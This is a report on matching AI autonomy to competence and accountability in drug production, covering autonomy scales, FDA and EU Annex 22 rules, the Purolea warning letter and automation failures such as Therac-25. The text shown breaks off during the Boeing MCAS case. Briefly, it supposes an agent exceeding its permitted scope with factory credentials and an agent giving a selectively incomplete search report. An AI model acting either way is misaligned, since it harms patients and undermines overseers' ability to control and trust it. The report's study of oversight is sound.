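# Giving AI systems autonomy over consequential actions such as drug production: matching control to competence, alignment and responsibility

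## What does it mean to give an AI system autonomy over an action?

An AI system has autonomy over an action to the extent that it carries the action out without a person deciding on it or approving it. A chatbot that answers a question has very little, since a person still has to read the answer and act on it. AI agents, which are programs built around one or more AI models, can have much more because they can also take actions such as editing a database, placing an order or adjusting a machine. When a mistake in such an action could injure people, an organisation has to decide how much of it the system may do alone, and on what evidence. Drug production is a useful case to study because its errors can reach patients and its rules already state who may approve what.

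*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of evaluation methods, points out that "agent" has no standard definition, and "autonomy" is not much better defined. The survey takes autonomy to be an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, which makes it a property of the software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) takes it to be the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, which makes it a design choice. Adding a "confirm" button that the user must press before anything happens would leave the agent's autonomy unchanged under the first definition but remove most of it under the second.

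SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, now avoids the word "autonomous". According to the standard, AI and robotics researchers long used the word for systems with both the ability and the authority to make decisions independently. Casual usage then broadened it to mean little more than "automated". But even the original meaning combines ability, authority and independence, which are different things and need separate names.

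### Ability, permission and independence

*Competence* is how reliably a system does a defined task correctly under the conditions in which it will be used. *Authority* is what an organisation permits the system to do, regardless of what it is able to do. *Autonomy*, as defined above, is how far the system carries out an action without a person deciding on it or approving it.

An AI system's authority is the set of actions open to it, and its autonomy depends on what part a person plays when it takes one of them. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching, so it has little authority but great autonomy. They also describe an agent that has many tools but asks its user for feedback before going on, which gives it much authority but little autonomy.

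A junior doctor may be able to prescribe a drug and still need a senior colleague's signature. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), who work at ExxonMobil, apply this distinction between capability and permission to the company's AI agents in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They rate each system on two five-level scales, one for capability (C1 to C5) and one for allowed autonomy (A1 to A5). The capability rating limits how much autonomy a system can be given. Reviewers then choose a level within that limit by weighing the possible impact, whether anyone can reverse the actions, and who is accountable. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, where the agent acts only when a person calls on it, the company should redesign the application before using it.

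The two deployed examples are each given one level less autonomy than their capability allows. The first system finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could pursue that goal unsupervised (C4), but the company keeps it under supervision (A3) because an unchecked repair can corrupt other data downstream. The second helps engineers who go through about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out tasks (C3), but the company lets it only advise (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is down the well. This is a company's account of its own practice, with no error rates or comparison with a more permissive setting. It is decent evidence that a firm can deliberately hold a system below its ability, but it doesn't show whether the firm picked the right levels.

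Written permission also does not by itself stop a system from exceeding it. An agent with a password to the factory's control software can change a setting even if its instructions don't allow it. Whether it does so depends partly on its *alignment*, which means pursuing what its principals (the people or organisation it acts for) intend and staying within its permitted scope, including when nobody is checking. Even a very competent system can lack alignment.

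### Scales of autonomy

The oldest widely used scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people and computers could share control of remote undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. The scale has ten levels. In the best-known wording, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first and has less and less obligation to tell the person afterwards. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

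The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters more than any other, though it looks small. Level 5 is *human approval*, often called human-in-the-loop, in which a person must accept each action before it takes effect, so nothing happens if that person is away. Level 6 is already a form of *human supervision*, or human-on-the-loop, in which the system acts unless the person watching it steps in, so the action goes through even if nobody is there. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of supervisory jobs in which operators had very high responsibility and very little to do.

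Some current frameworks do not clearly separate acting with a person's approval from acting without it. At level A3 of the ExxonMobil scheme, an agent may act if a person approves the action, if someone can reverse it, or if its effects can be mitigated. That is fine for a data-repair job, but if an action is irreversible, a reader could not tell from the level alone whether a person must approve it.

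*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides what an automated system does into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system often has no single level of autonomy. For example, software that helps to decide whether a batch of medicine is fit to sell might collect every laboratory result without human involvement, analyse the results while a chemist checks the unusual ones, and recommend a decision that it has no power to carry out. On the ten-level scale, this system is near the top for gathering information and at level 4 for choosing an action.

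The driving levels have a similar feature that casual talk of "a Level 4 car" hides. There are six:

- Level 0: the driver does everything.
- Level 1: a feature handles either steering or speed.
- Level 2: it handles both, and the driver watches the road and supervises.
- Level 3: the system does all the driving, but a person must be ready to take over on request.
- Level 4: the system also copes with its own failures, within stated conditions, and nobody needs to stand by.
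- Level 5: the same, without the restriction to stated conditions.

SAE International's levels of driving automation describe whichever feature is engaged, so a car can change levels during a trip. They also describe the role the design gives the person, even if the person doesn't perform it. For example, someone who stops watching the road with cruise control on still has the role of driver.

The standard also treats the conditions of use separately from the level of automation. It calls them the "operational design domain"; a more general term is *operating envelope*, the stated conditions, actions and limits within which a system may act alone. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed tracks behind barriers, while a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather needs far more technical ability. This is a problem for any scheme that caps autonomy according to general capability.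 Zheng and colleagues write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, yet their table allows the simplest systems nothing above A1. The shuttles suggest that the table is too strict. Competence at the particular task, within a particular envelope, is a better basis for a cap than general capability.

Feng and colleagues define the five levels of their scale by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an *operator*, who plans and directs while the agent helps on demand. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time. A *consultant* gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. The agent contacts an *approver* only when it is stuck, needs a password, or needs approval for a consequential action. An *observer* can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

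The "approver" level is the second most autonomous on the scale. Most actions go ahead without anyone's consent, though the name can suggest that a person accepts each one. How well the arrangement works depends on the list of actions that trigger a request for approval, and Feng and colleagues consider it an open problem how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential.

### What makes an action consequential

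An action is consequential if getting it wrong can cause serious harm, especially if the error is hard to reverse, hard to notice or quickly repeated. Those three features determine how much of the possible harm occurs.

Whether an action can be reversed depends heavily on the setting. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent's change to a software repository is reversible because the repository keeps the old version, but the commands an agent generates and executes for an industrial chemical process are not. The time it takes to notice an error matters just as much, because people can't fix an error they don't know about. Software can also repeat a mistake quickly. A person with a mistaken belief about a test result may misjudge a few batches before a colleague objects, whereas software with the same flaw applies it to every batch it sees, as fast as the data come in.

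*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an AI system from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, including reversibility, the spread of possible harm, the compounding of errors over time, and the authority to act. For autonomy, a system scores 1 if a person approves every action, 2 if a person supervises it, and 3 if it operates with no real-time oversight. A 3 on any dimension puts the system in the highest risk tier, whatever its other scores. An agent whose actions are irreversible therefore stays in that tier even if a person approves each one. This seems correct, since approval may make an error less likely but does not make it easier to undo.

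The sheet has gaps when the harm is physical. None of its twelve dimensions measures how long an error stays hidden. The "blast radius" dimension measures how widely harm spreads and gives the lowest score to harm affecting a single user, so on a literal reading an error that kills one patient scores 1.

### Making and releasing a medicine

Factories make most medicines in batches, each a defined quantity from one production run. For a tablet, a chemical plant first makes the active ingredient, often in a heated reactor. Operators then weigh and blend it with other ingredients and press the mixture into tablets. Laboratory staff test samples for identity, strength and purity. Many of those tests destroy the sample, so the laboratory examines only a small part of the batch, and reviewers rely heavily on the written record of how the factory made the rest. The batch waits in storage while they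 review the test results and the record. *Batch release* is the decision to allow the batch to go to patients. *Good manufacturing practice* (GMP, or CGMP in US texts, where the C means "current") is the binding set of quality rules for making, testing and releasing medicines. The *quality unit* is the group in the firm legally responsible for approving procedures and accepting or rejecting batches.

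An AI system could take on work at many points along that line, and the stakes differ enormously between them:

| | Drafting a procedure | Changing a reactor temperature | Releasing a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | None until someone follows the text | Usually a spoiled batch; at worst a runaway reaction | Injury or death of patients |
| **Reversibility** | Anyone can edit a draft | The temperature goes back; the chemistry often does not | A recall recovers unused stock, never doses already taken |
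| **Time to notice an error** | When a reviewer reads the draft | Minutes for the temperature, days for an impurity that only the laboratory can detect | Perhaps weeks or months, if doctors connect an illness with the medicine |
| **Speed of repetition** | Fast, though each draft waits for approval | Many times an hour | As fast as test results come in |

Drafting a procedure looks harmless in this comparison only because the quality unit must approve the draft before the factory uses it. An approved procedure applies to every later batch, so a subtle mistake in it could do more damage than one bad temperature setting. A temperature change takes effect at once, but later checks usually offer some protection, since the laboratory may still catch the spoiled batch and the quality unit can reject it. No such checks follow release, so the next person who could discover the error may well be a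 pharmacist or a patient.

That makes release the hardest case. A hypothetical plant makes 1,000 batches a year, 20 of which are defective before release, and an AI system decides which batches go out. (Whether drug rules would allow this at a real plant is a separate question.) The system can hold back a sound batch, which costs money and may leave patients without treatment if the medicine is scarce, or it can release a defective one. A system that released every batch would be right 98% of the time but would send all 20 defective batches to patients, so high overall accuracy is very weak evidence of safety.

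The system's competence is how well it picks out the 20 defective batches, and its authority is the plant's permission to mark a batch as released. With both fixed, the plant can still give the system very different degrees of autonomy. It can require a signature from the quality unit before each batch leaves, let batches leave automatically unless a supervisor objects in time, or ask nobody and wait for complaints. The plant makes about 19 batches a week, and a defective one appears roughly every two and a half weeks, so a person who signs or watches would spend nearly all of that time checking sound batches. Alignment is separate from all of these, and means that the system applies the plant's release criteria in the same way when a delivery is late and nobody is reading its reasons.

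## What are AI systems allowed to do in drug production?

An AI system in a US drug factory may do much of the work leading up to a batch's release, but it may not decide whether to release the batch. Federal rules give the quality unit the authority to accept or reject a batch, and in 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that a human member of that unit must clear what an AI agent produces. The European Union's draft rules focus more on which kinds of AI model a factory may use than on who must approve an action. They would bar chatbot-style models from important decisions regardless of human supervision, but would let some simpler models act without human approval.

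### Present uses

Drug makers already use AI to draft operating procedures, support investigations, analyse manufacturing data and monitor equipment, as the trade news site BioSpace reported in 2026. Some tools are purpose-built and others are consumer products. The article gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how common these uses are.

It also matters which part of a job the AI system takes over. Drapeau (2026), in *Pharma's Next AI Problem Is Authority*, separates six things that an agent might do with deviations, which are departures from an approved procedure or an expected result:

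- Observe: retrieve the past deviations linked to a set of equipment.
- Interpret: spot what may be a recurring failure.
- Recommend: propose a formal plan to correct the cause.
- Decide: put the event into one of several fixed categories.
- Execute: open the plan and assign the tasks.
- Approve: accept that the problem is solved and close the file.

The list resembles the four stages described by Parasuraman and colleagues, except that it separates approving an action from carrying it out. Drug factories have long made that distinction. For example, an operator may know why a batch is bad but have no authority to reject it. Most of the uses BioSpace lists seem to fall under the first three headings.

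Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, describes a system of this kind in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026). A European client had built a tool that read a deviation's description, asked the person reporting it a few questions, and proposed a risk class and a corrective plan. Every classification looked reasonable, and the quality team approved each one, which puts the tool at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

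Then a periodic review compared a few months of results by site. At one site, the model had rated every deviation medium or low. It had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. Its ratings depended on words such as "sterile", which the packaging site's reports lacked, so it underrated even some high-risk events. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site not covered by its training data.

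This account comes from one consultant, who doesn't name the client or give any counts. But the failure is easy to believe, and approving classifications one at a time was a poor way to find it.

Visual inspection and process control involve too many decisions for a person to approve each one. A camera that checks vials for cracks has to accept or reject each one almost at once, and a controller may adjust a reactor's temperature many times an hour. People define what counts as a defect and set the permitted temperature range beforehand, then review the batch afterwards. US rules have allowed such automation for decades. As Drapeau explains, section 211.68 of the federal drug regulations lets computerised systems perform manufacturing functions as long as only authorised staff can change the master records. The firm must also check the system's inputs and outputs for accuracy, with the frequency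 depending on how complex and reliable the system is.

So machines acting without approval are nothing new in a drug factory. The newer problem is software that has learned its behaviour from data, or that writes the instructions people will follow. (Laboratories in which an AI system picks and runs its own experiments mostly belong to early research, where GMP does not yet apply because nothing made there goes to patients.)

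### The Purolea warning letter

Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drug products, including two it sold for the relief of shingles and genital herpes. The FDA inspected the lab in October 2025 and described its findings in a warning letter dated 2 April 2026, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab MARCS-CMS 722591* (2026).

The firm had used AI agents to write its product specifications (the limits a product must meet), its procedures, and its master production or control records, which set out how to make every batch. It told the investigators that it did this to comply with FDA requirements. The FDA objected that nobody had properly reviewed the results. Section 211.22(c) of the regulations makes the quality unit responsible for approving or rejecting such documents, and in its letter the FDA treated the lack of review as a violation.

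The investigators also found that the firm had sold its products without process validation, which means showing that a process reliably makes a product that meets its specifications. The owner replied that she had not known the law required it, because the AI agent had never told her.

As far as the letter shows, these agents had no control over equipment and no power to approve anything. They still shaped the whole operation, because the people who held the authority adopted what the agents wrote and relied on them to know the law. Checking each AI-written document for mistakes would not necessarily have revealed the missing validation, because the firm didn't know it had to take that step. A reviewer can notice an omission like that only by knowing the requirements independently of the AI system.

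Purolea had many problems besides its use of AI. Investigators saw insects, filth, leaves and clutter, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outside. The firm released products without testing them for microbes. It relied on suppliers' certificates instead of testing ingredients properly, even for a type of ingredient whose contamination has caused fatal poisonings around the world. Its quality unit had not ensured that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

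James Boiani, an FDA regulatory lawyer at the firm Epstein Becker Green, told BioSpace that the problems came from replacing people with software. That goes further than the letter does. A firm with leaves on the floor and no microbial tests might well have skipped validation even if people had written its procedures. Boiani also called the case a traditional enforcement action in which AI was heavily involved, which seems more accurate.

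BioSpace describes the letter as apparently the first to deal explicitly with AI in drug manufacturing. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, in *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), earlier letters that touched on AI addressed whether a given AI system was itself a medical device that the FDA should regulate. A single letter to a badly run firm doesn't show how often AI causes trouble in drug factories, but it is better evidence of how the FDA will respond when a manufacturer blames its software.

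Purolea has stopped making drugs, although some of its unexpired products were still in distribution when the FDA wrote. If it resumes production and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised human representative of the quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

### How much review is enough?

Michael Davis, acting director of the FDA's drug centre, has since repeated that demand for the industry in general. He said that an expert from the quality unit must clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent "before it can be acted upon", according to *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), an article by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green in the National Law Review. Taken literally, this means a human must approve everything an agent does.

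Requiring a person to clear every output is workable for some tasks. The hypothetical plant from the previous section makes about 19 batches a week, so its quality unit could review every release recommendation. But if each batch held 100,000 tablets, a camera that inspected every tablet would produce about 100 million outputs a year, and requiring a person to clear each one would effectively ban the camera.

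The FDA probably means something narrower. The letter's examples are procedures and specifications, and section 211.68 already ties the amount of checking to a system's complexity and reliability. The scope may also depend on what the FDA means by "agent". Drapeau reports that when the FDA announced in December 2025 that it was giving its own staff agentic AI, it defined the term as systems that plan, reason and take several steps towards a goal. An inspection camera does none of this. But Purolea's "agents" may have done little more than write documents on request, so the FDA does not seem to use the word very strictly.

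The Epstein Becker Green lawyers would like the amount of review to fall as a tool proves more reliable. Without a clear statement allowing this, they say, quality staff have good reason to keep reviewing at full effort, because the FDA could hold them responsible for whatever they approve. Much of the savings expected from the AI system would then be lost. The lawyers suggest that the FDA could set up a voluntary programme to assess AI tools, as it has for some drug development tools, so that each manufacturer doesn't have to validate the same software alone. Vernessa Pollard, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told BioSpace that she expects FDA guidance on AI in GMP within a year or two.

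A rule about outputs must also define what counts as an output. Drapeau imagines an agent that searches ten years of deviation records and reports five relevant events. Nothing in the report is false, and a competent reviewer can assess all five events and approve it without learning that the agent left out a sixth, which mattered most.

The plant would face the same problem with batch release. Suppose an AI system reads each batch record and writes a one-page summary with a recommendation. If the quality reviewer still reads the whole record, the system provides a second opinion but saves little time. Reading only the summary would save a lot of time, but the reviewer would then depend on the system to have included the important facts. The reviewer's signature would look the same in both cases. The FDA's demand rules out release without human clearance, but so far it does not specify whether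 the reviewer must read the whole record.

### The EU's draft Annex 22

The EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP) include an annex on computerised systems, Annex 11. In July 2025 the EU opened a consultation on a new six-page annex on AI. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, the European Medicines Agency's inspectors' working group drafted it in cooperation with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of medicines inspectorates from inside and outside the EU. Factories outside the EU that export to it must also meet EU GMP, so the annex would apply well beyond Europe.

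PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers AI models in "critical" applications, which are those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models must be static, meaning they do not keep learning while in use, and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Generative AI and large language models should not be used in critical applications. They may be used in non-critical work, where qualified staff are responsible for ensuring that each output is suitable.

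Requiring a model to be static and deterministic keeps earlier test results valid. If a factory tests a model in March and the model changes itself in April, the March results come from a version that is no longer in use. A model can meet both conditions and still be wrong. If it misjudges packaging deviations, it will misjudge them in the same way every time.

The rest of the draft is mostly about testing, and several of its requirements apply to the packaging case. An expert in the process must describe the full range of inputs the model will receive, divided into subgroups where relevant. The draft gives geographical site as one example of a subgroup. The test data must include every subgroup, and the factory must monitor whether incoming data still fall within the range. A firm that had followed these steps would very likely have noticed that it had no test data from the packaging site.

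The text does not require a person to approve what a fully tested model does. Clause 3.1 refers to tasks that a model may "assist or automate", and the Commission's summary mentions human review "when necessary". If a person does take part, clauses 3.3 and 10.5 let the factory rely on that person in place of some of the testing. When a model only informs a human decision and the factory has therefore tested it less, clause 3.3 requires the description of the model's use to include the operator's responsibility. The factory must also monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. Under clause 10.5, it should keep records, and depending on the stakes and the amount of testing, this "may imply" review of every output.

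This is better than simply requiring a human in the loop because it accounts for the possibility that the reviewer will fail. But it also requires firms to show that a person reviews consistently, which most have little practice in. Bhandari finds that teams know far more about testing software. The phrase "may imply" also leaves the factory to decide when every output needs review, and the draft doesn't specify how much less testing a given amount of review can justify.

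Clause 4.3 requires a model's acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. To apply this to batch release, the plant would need to know how many of its 20 defective batches the present reviewers stop. A real plant knows which batches it rejected, but it learns about the defective ones it missed only through complaints or later tests, if at all. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, believes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate. The clause also does not address the possibility that a model might stop more of the 20 defective batches than the reviewers do but hold back more of the 980 sound ones. Whether that is better depends on how the plant weighs harm to a patient against a shortage.

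Under Clause 9.2, if the model's confidence score is very low, the factory should consider having it return "undecided" instead of an unreliable answer. For example, if the plant's system did this for 5% of batches, a person would have to judge 50 a year, or about one a week. That is a sensible use of a reviewer's time if the defective batches are among the 50, but a defective batch that the model classifies as sound with high confidence would not be.

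Applied to the same uses, the American and European approaches give rather different results:

| | FDA's position in 2026 | EU draft Annex 22 |
|---|---|---|
| **A language model drafts a procedure** | The quality unit must review and clear it | Acceptable if the use is non-critical, with a qualified person responsible for the output |
| **A trained camera model rejects tablets on its own** | Probably acceptable, with checks that depend on complexity and reliability | Acceptable after full testing, if the model is static and deterministic |
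| **A language model recommends which batches to release** | No rule against this type of model, but the quality unit must decide | Should not be used |
| **A static, deterministic model recommends which batches to release** | The quality unit must decide | Acceptable, perhaps with review of every output if the plant tested the model less |

The plant could not let the system release batches on its own in either place. The draft would not itself prevent this, but other EU rules require a named expert, the Qualified Person, to certify each batch.

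### The argument over generative AI

The exclusion of generative AI drew the strongest opposition. EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments on the draft in its notes of a February meeting with industry associations. The associations asked for more flexibility, including the use of language models in critical applications under a robust risk-based framework. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EMA inspectors' group, described the comments in similar terms in Bioprocess Online's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026). He said the drafters would have to decide whether to focus less on whether a model is deterministic and more on its impact on patients and products and on how a factory can reduce the risks.

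Drapeau makes a good case that determinism is the wrong test. Drug makers routinely validate things that vary, including biological assays whose results differ from run to run. They also depend on people, who may reach different conclusions from the same facts from one day to the next. Factories train staff, give them procedures, monitor their work and make a named person accountable for the decision, rather than requiring staff to be deterministic.

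However, the comparison with people is limited because every copy of a model has the same blind spot, as staff at the packaging site found. Two slightly unreliable human reviewers tend to make different mistakes, so one can catch what the other missed.

The draft's reasoning is also weak where it excludes language models because their outputs can vary. A firm could remove most of this variation by running a fixed copy of a model on its own computers and switching off the random choice of words. The draft would still exclude that model, even though the stated reason would hardly apply to it.

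Drapeau's other arguments, oddly enough, make the exclusion look more reasonable. He goes through the draft's remaining requirements and finds four that a language model from an outside supplier would struggle to meet:

- The factory must show that the developers never used the test data in training. Nobody can show this for a model trained on much of the web by a company that keeps its training data private.
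- The system must record which features of the input led to a decision. A language model can give a plausible account of its reasons, but that account is simply more output and may not describe how it reached the answer.
- Clause 9.2 needs a meaningful confidence score. A language model's probabilities concern which words come next, so it can be fluent, confident and wrong.
- The factory must control changes to the model. The supplier may change it without the factory being able to tell.

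Dropping the ban would therefore do little for the typical hosted chatbot unless the EU also relaxed these requirements, which are harder to argue against than the requirement for determinism. A fixed copy that the factory controls would solve the last of the four problems but leave most of the others.

Drapeau proposes qualifying a particular person using a particular version of a system for a particular task, instead of trying to validate the model by itself. His precedent comes from sterile manufacturing, where staff periodically run the whole filling process with a growth medium in place of the drug. This tests the room, the process and the people together, and the run fails if any of them fails. An equivalent for AI would test whether a reviewer under realistic time pressure can spot an invented reference or a fact the model has altered. In his later article, he adds the agent's permissions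 to what the firm has to qualify. If an agent that had only drafted recommendations gained the power to start workflows, it would need a new assessment even if the model and the reviewer stayed the same.

That addition fills a gap, because the draft never mentions agents and treats a model mainly as something that predicts or classifies. Manufacturers can infer that an agent built on a language model is excluded from critical uses. But if the final annex allows language models in those uses, it will need to cover systems that take actions, which the present text barely covers.

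### Where the rules stand

The EMA held a workshop on these questions on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open day for experts and a closed day for the drafters. *Good manufacturing practice*, the EMA's announcement of the event, lists the agency's questions. Several concern guardrails, the controls placed around a model to block or catch bad outputs. The agency asked how reliably guardrails can prevent invented data, what evidence would show that they work, and how much human oversight a factory would still need. It also asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough.

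That last question is the important one, and it matters who answers it. The EMA invited academics and other regulators as well as industry, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry and professional bodies for all six topics. EFPIA, the European drug makers' federation, was due to present three of them. Such people know the factories best, and many work for firms that want to use the technology. The EMA said it expected the workshop to produce a report.

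In February the EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027. According to Bhandari, the text was still a consultation draft in early November 2026. The exclusion of generative AI is therefore still a proposal, and its drafters are reconsidering it.

The FDA has no equivalent of Annex 22. Its draft guidance of January 2025 is more general, and Drapeau summarises it as a seven-step assessment of a model's credibility for one defined context of use. The evidence must be good enough for that use, given the risk, but the guidance excludes no type of model in advance. This is close to judging competence at a particular task within a particular range of conditions. It is less predictable for manufacturers, because they can't look up whether a planned use is acceptable.

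In January 2026, the FDA and the EMA jointly published guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development. They expect to publish a shared glossary of about 50 AI terms in the last quarter of 2026. Industry has asked for practical help, such as templates, checklists and worked examples. At the February meeting, the regulators replied that very detailed rules may not be feasible, because so much depends on context and companies remain responsible for complying.

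## What happened when automated systems were given too much control?

In each of these five cases, an organisation gave an automated system more authority than the evidence of its competence supported. The systems are a radiation machine, a stock-trading program, a flight-control function, a welfare-debt scheme and an AI coding agent. Only the coding agent had learned its behaviour from data. The other four followed fixed rules that people had written, but they are still useful precedents because much of what went wrong came from what people allowed the systems to do and which checks they left out.

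### The Therac-25 radiation machine

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, the machine aimed an electron beam at a target, and this beam was about 100 times as strong as the one used to treat patients directly. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each treatment. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was in the wrong position, the patient received an enormous overdose.

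Nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, according to Leveson's *Medical Devices*. The standard account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), draws on lawsuits and regulators' files.

The operator typed in a prescription and pressed a key to turn on the beam. The software did almost everything else, including setting the beam, positioning the turntable, and checking that the machine was ready to fire.

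AECL had little evidence that the software could do this safely. One programmer had written it over several years, building on the program for an earlier machine. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but when they questioned him he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. A 1983 safety analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. It gave no justification for the number and explicitly left out programming errors.

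The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the settings were unsafe. AECL decided not to duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

In March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron. She corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within about eight seconds. The software took those eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, but a programming error made it stop checking for edits early in that period. As a result, the turntable moved to the position for electrons, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

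The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also displayed a dose that was far too low, because the actual dose had overwhelmed the sensors. The operator could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. She was used to harmless stoppages (a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 on some days), so she pressed the key to proceed. The second beam hit the patient as he was getting up to look for help.

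This was at least the fourth overdose. After one in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It redesigned the switch mechanism and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed strange burns that December, hospital staff ruled out an overdose partly because of that figure. Canadian regulators had asked AECL to make the machine shut down fully after a dose-rate malfunction. AECL instead cut the number of times an operator could press "proceed" from five to three.

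The Tyler centre found no electrical fault and returned the machine to use, and four days later it burned a second man. The centre's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could reproduce the malfunction, which depended on how fast she typed. AECL's engineer couldn't reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

Eleven machines were installed, and they gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads; the first Tyler patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000. Both Tyler patients died from their overdoses. A different programming error caused a 1987 overdose at Yakima, and the patient, who was already terminally ill, died of complications related to it.

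The best evidence about the cause comes from the older machine, the Therac-20. A physicist in Chicago found that his had the same software error as the machine in Tyler. Whenever new students practised on it, their odd ways of editing the settings blew fuses, and the beam stayed off. The error was fatal in Tyler but only a nuisance in Chicago because the Therac-20 had independent interlocks, which the Tyler machine lacked.

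### Knight Capital's trading software

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the stock exchanges without human approval. The main account of SMARS's failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

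In July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, which still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old function counted the shares it bought so it would stop when it had filled an order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether the old function still worked. The new code reused the signal that had once switched the old function on.

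Nobody had any evidence about how the eighth server would behave, although the router had a long record of sending orders correctly and the new code worked on the other seven. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls the year before and found them satisfactory, but they had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

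Knight lacked several simple checks. It did not require a second technician to confirm the installation. It had no system to compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, or to stop the router automatically. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. A person had to watch the main monitoring tool and remember the limits, which it did not display.

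When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping. Knight's staff soon saw the positions growing but could not tell where they came from. They tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, but that made those servers run the old function too.

Over 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth more than $6 billion and lost over $460 million on them. The trading also moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so other investors paid or received the wrong prices. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013).

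Knight had some warning before the market opened at 9:30 that morning. From about 8:01, its systems sent a group of staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error in the router. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC also criticised Knight's response to an incident the previous October, when it lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on test data. Knight had fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

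### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives a detailed account. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, and for the second crash they had only an interim accident report.

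MCAS could repeatedly push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on a reading from one of two sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had certified the aircraft in March 2017, but the safety case relied on pilots to correct MCAS if it malfunctioned. Federal guidance assumed they would react within four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing did not share this result with the FAA or the airlines, and the rules did not require it to.

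The second sensor could have provided a check, but MCAS did not compare the two readings. Boeing had also certified an alert to tell pilots when the sensors disagreed, but it did not work on most of the aircraft. Pilots were a poor final safeguard because most did not know that MCAS existed. In 2016, a Boeing employee authorised to act on the FAA's behalf raised concerns inside the company about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation. He did not pass them to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design enough to address them.

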